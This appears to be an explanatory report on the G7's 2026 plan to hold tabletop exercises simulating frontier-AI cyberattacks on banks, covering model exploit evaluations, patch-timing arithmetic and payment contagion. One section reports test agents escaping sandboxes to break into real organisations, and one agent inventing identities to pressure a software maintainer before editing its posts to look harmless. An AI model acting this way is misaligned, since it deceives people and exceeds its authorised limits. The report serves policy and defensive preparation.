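# The G7's planned exercises for AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks

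## What the G7 agreed in Bangkok

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum of large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2026, their finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to rehearse together for cyberattacks on the financial system that use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They plan to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis without touching live systems. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October, the day after the ministers and governors met in Bangkok. The plan did not yet have a date, scenario or list of participants.

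### The finance track and its experts

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors hold their own meetings, separate from the yearly summit of presidents and prime ministers. Officials call this the finance track. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and it cannot give orders to banks. Its agreements are political commitments, which each country's ministry, central bank and supervisors have to carry out under their own laws. The presidency passes to another country each January, and the country that holds it hosts and chairs the meetings and proposes what to discuss. France holds the presidency in 2026.

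Ministers meet only briefly, so other people prepare most of what they approve. The finance deputies, who are senior finance ministry and central bank officials, do this for the whole agenda, from aid for Ukraine to tax. The G7 Cyber Expert Group also advises ministers and governors on cybersecurity in the financial sector. The Group already runs a cross-border coordination exercise, in which financial authorities from all seven countries practise their response to a large cyberattack. It ran one in 2024 and another in May 2026. The G7 was therefore familiar with joint exercises before Bangkok, and the October plan is new because it focuses on AI-enabled attacks.

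Finance ministries care about frontier AI because it can help attackers find and exploit flaws in banks' software. Every bank runs programs with undiscovered flaws, and an attacker who finds one before the bank repairs it may be able to get in. Finding such flaws used to take skilled people a long time. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) explains that AI can shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Because financial firms rely on common infrastructure and suppliers, one incident can reach several of them. Security staff at each bank have to deal with the faster attacks, but no single firm can manage their spread, which makes it a problem for ministers and central banks.

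In a tabletop exercise, the organisers write a scenario in advance and release it to the players in stages. At each stage the players, who usually keep their real-life roles, explain whom they would call, which legal powers they would use and what they would tell the public. No computer systems are attacked. The method suits questions about people and procedures, such as whether a supervisor in one country knows which official to call in another, and whether the two would give the public the same account.

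### From Tokyo to Paris

Katayama, who is also Japan's minister of state for financial services, had been pressing the issue since the spring. On 24 April she met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the country's three largest banks, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the National Cybersecurity Office to discuss AI-related threats. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) records that she told them that, after recent talks at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), she regarded the threat as "already upon us". At a press conference on 12 May, which the agency also translated, she said she had argued in talks with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that allies should respond together to the cyber threats that come with advances in AI, and that Bessent had agreed.

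The G7 ministers and governors met in Paris on 18 May and published a joint statement the next day. Its paragraph on cybersecurity is the closest thing to a written mandate for the October plan. The G7 (2026) wrote that the Cyber Expert Group was doing extra work "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier AI models". The Group was to map the risks and opportunities that AI creates for cybersecurity and, where appropriate, to improve the exchange of information and identify best practices.

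That is a programme of study, but the paragraph opens with a stronger commitment to improve "our shared response capabilities" and the preparedness of the financial sector. The ministers cited the completed coordination exercise as an example. They also gave the Cyber Expert Group tasks on managing cyber incidents and on broader threat assessments. But they did not connect these items, and they did not ask for an exercise about AI anywhere in the paragraph. Such an exercise fits easily within preparedness but goes beyond what the ministers wrote in May, which would explain why the idea went through the deputies and back to the ministers for approval.

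The communiqué also has a paragraph on AI that is separate from the exercise plan. In it, the ministers welcomed talks between public authorities and global financial institutions on AI's opportunities and risks, and looked ahead to survey results on how businesses are adopting the technology. They planned to publish an updated "G7 AI dashboard", which covers the spread of AI through the economy, in November.

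At their June summit in Evian, France, the G7's leaders promised closer ties on AI and worked on a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Katayama did not mention that scheme in her reported remarks on the exercises. The G7's finance track connects the Paris and Bangkok discussions.

By early July, Katayama was describing a different joint task. In Adnkronos' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), she argued that financial institutions had to decide which systems to repair first, because an advanced model might detect more flaws than they could fix. She wanted them to identify critical areas beforehand, such as measures against deposit outflows, and said the G7 would discuss criteria for this. At the time, she was negotiating with the United States to get Japan's major financial institutions access to models such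 as US company Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has a reputation for finding vulnerabilities. Setting criteria for repairs is different from rehearsing a crisis, but the first leads to the second, because a bank that cannot fix every flaw has to plan for a successful attack.

Several events then made the danger more concrete. At the end of July, the public learned that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions without constant human direction, had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Коммерсантъ, *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков*, 2026). Attackers also exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people at South Korean banks, reportedly using advanced AI tools (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally,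 issued a warning in August, and the IMF issued another days before the ministers met.

### The meeting and the announcement

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, alongside the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Their G20 counterparts met there the same day. The plan became public when the Financial Times reported that the G7 finance ministers were working on "simulated AI attacks" against their countries' largest banks. According to Коммерсантъ's summary of the story, the ministers wanted a mechanism for exercises to prepare banks for future attacks by advanced AI models, and it might come to resemble the stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis.

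*片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」* (春夏冬, 2026) quotes Katayama's remarks at her press conference on 16 October, which also appear in the Japanese finance ministry's record. She listed the points that Japan had raised at the meetings, which were the diversification of supply chains, the risks from AI, and global trade and payment imbalances. On AI she said 「G7等で今後机上演習をやることになりました」, roughly "we are now going to hold tabletop exercises in the G7 and so on". She called this a big step forward.

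The sentence is loosely worded. Its verb form presents a decision as something that has come about, without naming who made it. The suffix 等 ("and so on") could cover exercises in other forums, but Japanese officials use it so freely that it may mean nothing here. Katayama's quoted words also don't mention banks or cyberattacks; those details come from the context and from what she and her ministry told reporters.

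It is less clear where she said this. The ministry lists the event as a press conference after a cabinet meeting, a type of event normally held in Tokyo, but it also gives 16 October as the date of her speech to the annual meetings in Bangkok. News reports based on Reuters say only that she spoke to journalists after the G7 meeting.

Those reports also describe the procedure, which her quoted sentence leaves out. Katayama told reporters that the deputies had discussed the idea of tabletop exercises on frontier AI and that the ministers had now approved it. Colliander and 24 Канал's *Нова загроза змусила країни G7 готуватися до перевірки системи захисту банків* (2026) both relay this from Reuters, so their agreement helps check the translation but doesn't independently confirm the event. Katayama's account does show that the plan took the usual route through the finance track. Officials worked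 on it first, and the ministers' approval gave them a mandate to continue.

An official at the Japanese finance ministry said the authorities would simulate AI-driven cyberattacks, test their existing response procedures against them and revise their crisis handbooks based on the results. The official added that private financial institutions might also take part, depending on the scenario. Antipov (2026), in *Большая семерка устраивает учения против боевых нейросетей, пока банкиры спешно переписывают инструкции*, gives the same account on a Russian security news site and adds that the G7's financial authorities will write the scenarios themselves.

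The press described three different kinds of exercise. In the Russian daily's summary of the Financial Times story, the exercises would test banks. In an Italian summary of the same story, they would be tabletop exercises to assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are. The Japanese official described a test of public authorities and their procedures, which banks might be invited to join. The official's version deserves the most weight because it comes from a ministry that took part in the decision and is the only one that includes a use for the results.

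It also weakens the comparison with stress tests. In a stress test, a regulator specifies a severe recession, each bank calculates its losses, and the regulator checks whether the bank would have enough capital left. A bank that falls short may have to raise more capital or pay out less to its shareholders. The exercises the official described have no such threshold and no penalty for falling short, and banks might not take part. Like stress tests, they involve imagining a bad case before it happens. Ministers could make the exercises stricter later, but nobody has reported a decision to do so.

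Evidence from Sweden gives some reason to suspect that existing crisis plans need work. Finansinspektionen, the country's financial supervisor, examined 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading platforms and reported in May that many Swedish financial firms did not meet the European Union's rules on digital resilience. The findings included weaknesses in the firms' continuity, crisis and recovery plans, according to Colliander. Sweden is outside the G7, and the G7 exercises would start with the plans of authorities, not firms. Still, if supervised companies with a legal duty to prepare had such gaps, arrangements between seven countries probably have some too.

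### What the French presidency confirmed

France, which held the G7 presidency, issued a statement on the Bangkok meeting. The Italian news agency Radiocor quoted the sentence on AI in its 16 October dispatch, *G7*. According to that sentence, the ministers and governors had discussed the impact of frontier AI models on cyber risk in the financial sector, and ways to "strengthen collective preparedness". Radiocor judged that this confirmed the Financial Times story "in part".

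Katayama reported a decision to hold exercises, but in the quoted French sentence the ministers "discussed" the subject, with no mention of exercises. "Collective preparedness" could cover tabletop exercises, but it could equally cover shared intelligence or common standards for repairing software. It is unclear from the dispatch whether the French statement mentions exercises elsewhere.

The difference between the French chair's statement and Katayama's account need not reflect a disagreement. A chair's statement tends to be cautious, while Katayama was telling a domestic audience what Japan had achieved and had a motive to make the result sound firm. But she made the claim on the record and described how the deputies had prepared the plan, and the Financial Times had a version of it before the French statement appeared. No G7 government publicly contradicted her in that week's reports.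 The ministers most likely did approve the exercises in principle and left the design to officials. However, only one government has explicitly said that they approved anything, and there is no Bangkok equivalent of the Paris communiqué in which all seven governments commit themselves to an exercise. 春夏冬 observed that on 18 October the Japanese finance ministry's G20 page still carried no statement from the Bangkok meetings.

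Because the ministers announced the exercises at a press conference rather than in a communiqué that set a deadline and named an organiser, outsiders will have far less to hold them to in the months ahead.

### What the ministers left open

EconoTimes reported that officials had announced no date for the exercises as of 17 October. Antipov also found no technical details, and wrote that the G7 had not yet decided who would take part or what the scenarios would contain. Katayama spoke of exercises in general, and it is unclear from the reports how many there will be or whether they will be held regularly. No one has said whether the authorities will publish the results.

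None of the October accounts identifies an organiser for the exercises either. The Cyber Expert Group is the obvious candidate because it has the experience and contacts. The Bank of Canada (2026) reported that the Group's 2026 exercise brought together finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities in a scenario that spanned all the G7's jurisdictions. The Group's work on frontier AI under the Paris communiqué would also give the scenario writers material. The deputies could adapt the cross-border coordination exercise to include an AI-equipped attacker, or they could set up something separate that involves more senior people. These would be different events, because the Group's specialists can test whether a procedure works, but ministers and governors would have to decide, in a real crisis, whether to spend public money or address a frightened public.

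The G7's digital and technology ministers are also working on AI. They met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people, and the chair issued a statement on AI security. One option under consideration is a high-level group of specialists on frontier AI, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). This work involves different ministries, and the statement is not a follow-up to Bangkok. There is a risk of duplication, since an expert group on the safety of frontier models would know things about the simulated attacker that finance officials do not.

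Countries outside the G7 also have an interest in the outcome. Eelco Heinen, the Dutch finance minister, complained in Bangkok that everyone was looking at the same "black box". Kommersant quoted him as saying that a few countries own the technology while the whole world could suffer from it. Dutch banks trade and settle payments with banks in the G7 every day. If only G7 countries take part in the exercises, other countries will depend on what the G7 chooses to share afterwards.

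The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France on 1 January 2027. It will then chair the ministers' and deputies' meetings and have the first say over their agenda. Unless the exercises take place before then, the US Treasury will have the most influence over when they happen and how much of the ministers' time they get. A new presidency can neglect a project it inherits, and the G7 has no secretariat to keep the work going.

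There are still reasons to expect continuity. Bessent accepted Katayama's case for a joint response in May, before the G7 had any plan for an exercise. Leadership of the Cyber Expert Group does not rotate with the presidency, unlike that of the ministers' meetings, and the US Treasury and the Bank of England have led the group together in recent years. Anthropic and OpenAI are also based in the United States, so the government holding the presidency will be the one best placed to ask the developers of frontier models what an attacker could do with them.

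## Deciding what the simulated attacker can do

A tabletop exercise has no real attacker, so its organisers have to decide how fast the simulated one works, how many firms it can attack at once and how skilled it is. Those assumptions determine how much time everyone else has to respond. If the attacker needs a month to exploit a newly announced flaw, officials can warn banks and share information across seven countries before much damage is done, but if it needs only an afternoon, some banks will already have intruders in their systems when the ministries hold their first call.

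### The official view of the threat

The G7's description of AI-enabled attacks is older than the models that worry ministers now. In a statement dated September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) warned that attackers could use AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to their victims, produce deepfakes, search networks and software for weaknesses faster, and build malicious programs that change to avoid detection. It also warned that attackers could get in through banks' own AI systems, for instance by feeding them manipulated data or instructions.

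The Group set no guidance or regulatory expectations and gave no speeds or quantities for these dangers. It suggested that firms consider whether their incident response plans cover AI-enhanced attacks, and an exercise is one way to test that.

Almost a year later, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the threat, as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The board published his letter, dated 28 August 2026, on 31 August. The FSB (2026) summary identifies the effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's central claim that frontier AI models may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk".

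Bailey was more specific about preparation. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported that he wanted firms and technology providers to plan for severe scenarios in which several firms fail at once, or a technology they share fails. He also wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. He asked governments to close the gaps in their safeguards on the release of advanced models. But the letter was only two pages long, according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026), and a scenario writer can't get an attack speed from it.

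The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) describes attacks and automated defences that run at machine speed and can outpace human response. Players in a tabletop exercise talk at human speed, so to represent a fast attacker, the organisers may have to write injects (new information handed to players) that describe several hours of damage already done.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

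The organisers have to get actual numbers from tests of the models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and initially gave only selected partners access, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to check the results.

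The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total. Professional security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and by morning they had a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to attack). Scenario writers have tended to need a state or an elite criminal group to make an advanced attack believable, but they may now need only someone with access to a model like this.

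A flaw in an operating system or a browser affects thousands of banks. A bank's in-house software is harder for outsiders to study because they can't read its source code. An attacker who finds a flaw also has more to do before they can empty an account or stop a payment system. Still, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for risks to the EU's financial system, found consistent evidence that frontier AI models can discover flaws. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, but concludes that these models can find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious.

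Attackers can exploit known flaws as well as undiscovered ones. When a software maker publishes a patch to fix a flaw, anyone can compare the new version with the old one to find what was wrong, and machines without the patch remain open to attack. Working backwards from a patch used to take scarce experts a long time, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis of 25 such flaws by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

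In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI shortens that delay. (An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public.) They gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. The model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight within about 12 hours. The patches in this test appeared in Firefox's public source code a median of 19 days before users received them, so an attacker could have had a working exploit well before most users could install the fix.

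The researchers then tested the model on 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows. Because the source code is secret, the model had to work from the finished program. It produced eight complete exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them. Banks that use such ratings to decide what to repair first may be relying on estimates of what human attackers can do.

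These are strong results about one stage of an attack. The Firefox test ran the code engine without the rest of the browser and its protections. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that a real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money. For a bank with good monitoring, the tests justify a much shorter warning period but don't measure the odds of a break-in.

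### Running whole intrusions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked at the later stages. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

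AISI also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

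The important limitation for a bank scenario is that these networks had no security staff watching for intruders and few tools to block them. The model also started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank is probably well defended, but some of its suppliers and smaller competitors may not be.

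Cost does little to limit the number of attempts. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that a full attack of this length would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much with other leading models. One attempt on each of 200 firms would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million with Mythos Preview, the most expensive model. A state or a large criminal group could afford that, although many of the attempts would fail. A human team would struggle to run 200 intrusions at once, whatever its budget, because it would run out of experts.

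These models are also improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November estimate had been a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend. Its tests had become too short to measure the best models properly.

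Criminals may not have the best models, since developers restrict access to them and filter requests. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. If that delay also applied to Mythos Preview, criminals could have had something comparable between August and November 2026. It may not apply, as AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in ability. Even so, an exercise held in 2027 should probably not assume that only a government could obtain the abilities Mythos Preview had in April 2026.

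### When test models attacked real systems

In 2026, several AI developers and testers found that their models had gone beyond the test and attacked real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July after exploiting a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment. The disclosure of that break-in led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident.

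The models in these tests were told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. In another, Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.

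Anthropic described the techniques as basic, such as guessing weak passwords. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. This is some of the best evidence on real targets, but it isn't evidence about banks with strong defences, because the models got in where security was poor. It does show how long an attack can continue without a person directing it. Anthropic put the runs at 10 to 34 hours of active work in its fuller assessment in September. It also found that the filters on one of its commercial models would have blocked the three main incidents. The tests ran without such filters, and an attacker using an open-weight model would not face them either.

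The clearest evidence on deception comes from an incident at AISI itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a cyber challenge 122 times in July with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

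The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident is evidence that a model can plan and sustain a deception without being told to, and that a careful person can stop it. AISI thought that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on human vigilance. A bank has thousands of employees, and an attacker running many conversations at once needs only one of them to be less careful. Nobody has published a comparable test on bank staff, so organisers can only guess what share of them would be deceived.

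These incidents also suggest a kind of attacker that a traditional scenario would leave out. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI wanted to attack those organisations. A crisis that began this way would involve no ransom demand and no hostile government to blame, and the people best able to stop the attack might not know it was happening.

### What criminals and states have done so far

There is less evidence of deliberate use. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, including financial institutions, and had broken into a small number of them. The AI did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. The attacks on South Korean banks in 2026 reportedly involved advanced AI tools as well, but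 public accounts give little detail about what the tools contributed.

Wider statistics don't settle how capable the simulated attacker should be. Aldasoro and colleagues found that reported data breaches rose sharply in 2025 and that a growing share were automated, but said the data show more about the type of incident than about the tools used, because attackers don't report themselves. At the end of August 2026, The Record noted that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. On this evidence, most attackers were not yet doing what laboratory tests show they could do. They may lack access to the best models, or their attacks may have gone unnoticed, as happened at two of the organisations that Claude entered.

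### What defenders gain

Banks can use the same models, and some already do. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that Japan's three largest banks secured access to Mythos and other advanced models in 2026. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reports that in May, banks in the United States, Europe and Japan were speeding up repairs after AI tools had found new flaws, and that smaller banks were relying on information from larger ones.

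Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI models with fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for making software safer. A software maker can use AI to remove flaws before it releases a product, which protects every customer at once. In an early sign of this, Firefox's developers fixed six times as many security bugs each month after Mythos Preview was announced, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

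Aldasoro and colleagues are less optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders. Because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in, cheaper tools can favour the attacker even if both sides adopt them equally fast. Their data also show that defenders face more critical software flaws. The number published each day rose from about ten in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026, although growth in the software industry and in the number of security researchers may explain part of the rise.

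The best evidence from financial firms supports a mixed view. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked firms how they were using and preparing for these models, and published their answers in September 2026. Firms told the FCA that AI helped them find, check and rank flaws much faster, and showed how minor flaws could combine into a serious route of attack, which traditional scans can miss. But the firms could not repair flaws as fast as they found them. Experts had to discard many of the models' findings, and the genuine ones still strained the teams that test and install repairs.

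The FCA gave no figures for attacks prevented or repair times, so its review can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, but it does identify where banks are slow. An AI model can find a flaw in minutes, but a bank still has to test the repair, check that it won't break a payment service and find a safe time to install it. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) makes a similar point: the benefits depend on investment in governance and human oversight. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect a difficult transition before defenders come out ahead. The G7's exercises will most likely take place during that transition, so the simulated banks should have AI tools too, with realistic delays in acting on what the tools find.

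### An illustration: 200 firms with the same flaw

An invented example, unconnected with the G7's plans, shows how much the attacker's speed matters. Suppose 200 financial firms use the same software, and its maker announces a flaw and publishes a patch. Each day, 5% of the firms still exposed install the patch, so after *t* days the number still exposed is 200 × 0.95^*t*.

An attacker who needs 30 days to build a working exploit finds about 43 firms exposed, while one who needs a single day finds 190, even though the firms behave the same way in both cases. The table also shows the results if the firms patch twice as fast.

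| Days until the attack is ready | Firms exposed if 5% patch each day | Firms exposed if 10% patch each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 180 |
| 7 | 140 | 96 |
| 30 | 43 | 8 |

Doubling the speed of patching protects 35 more firms against the slow attacker but only ten more against the fast one. About 79% of the firms would have to install the patch on the first day to hold the one-day attacker to 43 exposed firms. Few large organisations patch that quickly. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11. Firms therefore also need other protections against a fast attacker, such as disconnecting the vulnerable system until they can repair it.

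The model leaves out the steps between exposure and a breach, when the attacker still has to reach the vulnerable system and get past other defences. It also assumes that firms patch at a constant rate, though many would hurry once they heard of an attack, and a few old systems might stay unpatched for months. It counts a small broker and a major clearing bank equally, and ignores how trouble at one firm can spread to others. Finally, it assumes that a patch exists. If the attacker finds the flaw before the software maker does, all 200 firms are exposed and have no patch to install.

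### A plausible attacker or an extreme one

The organisers could model the attacker on the published evidence. It would turn a new patch into a working exploit within a day, try to break into many firms at once and send staff convincing messages. It would get into some weakly protected firms and suppliers, while well-defended banks would detect it or keep it out. Most of these abilities have appeared in tests, so players would find the scenario hard to dismiss as science fiction. The scenario would test whether existing arrangements can keep up with faster attacks, including how quickly a supervisor learns of an intrusion and warns other countries, and how banks choose which systems to repair first.

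An extreme attacker would have abilities that nobody has demonstrated against a well-defended bank. It might use an unknown flaw to enter major banks in all seven countries on the same day and then destroy their data. The UK's National Risk Register already includes a similarly severe outcome, an attack on financial infrastructure that overwrites data on hard drives. The Record notes that recovery in that scenario could take years and that people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw money. An exercise with such an attacker tests which services authorities restore first once their normal procedures have failed, what they tell the public, and whether they have the legal powers they need. But if the attacker can defeat every defence, the players learn little because their decisions no longer make a difference.

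Aldasoro and colleagues recommend elements of both: exercises with faster attacks that leave defenders less time, and practical tools for designing extreme scenarios. One exercise could begin with the plausible attacker and become more severe later, as long as the organisers tell players when the scenario goes beyond the evidence. Otherwise a ministry might rewrite a sound procedure because it failed against an attacker that does not exist.

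If there is time for only one setting, the plausible attacker is the better fit, because the Japanese finance ministry official described the exercises as a test of existing procedures. The attacker's abilities should match what real attackers are likely to have on the day of the exercise. Otherwise, a scenario that takes six months to write and approve could be out of date by the time it is used.

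## Choosing which financial service fails

Ministers and central bankers need to get involved in an intrusion at one bank only when it stops a service that other firms or the public depend on, such as wage payments or the settlement of bond trades. The scenario writers therefore need to choose a service as well as an attacker, and to explain believably how trouble at one firm spreads to others. The G7 has not named a service.

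### The IMF's warning

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) came out in Bangkok on 13 October, two days before the G7 ministers met there. Antipov presented the exercises as following from an IMF warning that an AI-enabled attack on a critical banking service could undermine customer and market confidence. Antipov added that this was a possible scenario, not an incident.

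The IMF's argument was broader than that summary. It counted cyber threats among "three salient risks ahead", alongside a fall in AI-related share prices and a sharp rise in government bond yields. It said these risks could become systemic "if they are amplified by underlying vulnerabilities", as quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), which is otherwise a polemic against the IMF. In that case, the IMF expected damage to the basic functions of finance and to the supply of credit, and then serious harm to the economy, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.

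Two IMF officials, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), discussed cyber risk in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article published with the report. They wrote that an incident at a major bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could interrupt payments, trading or access to deposits, and that the disruption could spread because financial firms are closely linked. They expected frontier AI to speed up both attacks and defences.

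The numbers behind this warning mostly concern how attacks begin. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, software makers had almost no time to issue a patch before attackers exploited the flaw in more than 70% of reported cases in 2026. In 2021 that share was less than half as large, and software makers typically had close to 300 days. The IMF's June note on AI and cybersecurity charts what looks like the same measure, but its percentage covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. The figure is good evidence that attackers now exploit flaws sooner, but scenario writers can't use it to work out what happens to a payment system afterwards.

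The IMF also ran a stress test of market losses, in which banks with 22% of the world's banking assets fell below their regulatory capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier. The test is relevant to cyber risk only because a bank that is already weak is less able to absorb another shock. The claim that a successful attack could cause a loss of confidence therefore rests on reasoning about how finance works, much of which the IMF had set out earlier in the year.

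In May, the IMF warned that extreme losses from a cyber incident could "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets". It worried most about correlated failure, in which many firms go down together because they share a weakness. City AM's headline, *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*, was stronger than the IMF's own phrase, "a potential macro-financial shock". In the June note, five IMF staff members made the same case at length. They were more concerned about old kinds of attack hitting many firms at once than about new kinds.

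So far, no cyberattack has caused a financial crisis, as the IMF acknowledged in its April 2024 stability report. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) cites that report's estimate of $12 billion in direct losses to financial firms over two decades, which is about what the largest US bank earns in a quarter. If a cyberattack does cause a crisis, it will probably do so mainly by stopping financial services, with stolen money a minor factor.

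### A bank that can receive but not send

Banks settle large payments with each other by moving reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. They don't keep enough reserves to cover a whole day's outgoing payments, so they rely on money coming in during the day to fund some of them. If one large bank stops sending, the banks that were waiting for its payments may run short, even though nobody has attacked them.

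In a hypothetical system of five banks, each bank pays 25 a day to each of the other four and holds reserves of 40. On a normal day every bank sends 100 and receives 100, so its reserves don't change. Then an attack leaves one bank, A, able to receive payments but not to send them. Each of the other four still sends 100 but receives only 75, so its reserves fall to 15 by the end of the first day. On the second day each of the four has 90, made up of the 15 in reserve and the 75 it receives, but owes 100, so it is 10 short.

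The five banks still have the 200 they started with between them, but after the first day A holds 140 of it. If the others send A their remaining 60 on the second day, A will hold all 200 and be unable to pay anyone.

The healthy banks can act before the original fault is fixed, and their reaction matters more than the fault itself. The table shows the first day under three policies, assuming the banks adopt them that morning.

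| What the four healthy banks do | Payments completed (normally 500) | Change in each healthy bank's reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone as usual | 400 | −25 |
| Pay each other but not A | 300 | 0 |
| Pay nobody | 0 | 0 |

Cutting off A stops the drain but leaves A's customers without their incoming payments. It also requires the other banks to know that A is the problem and to trust each other to keep paying. A treasurer who lacks that knowledge and trust can protect the bank's reserves just as well by paying nobody. If all four do that, a fault at one bank stops the whole system.

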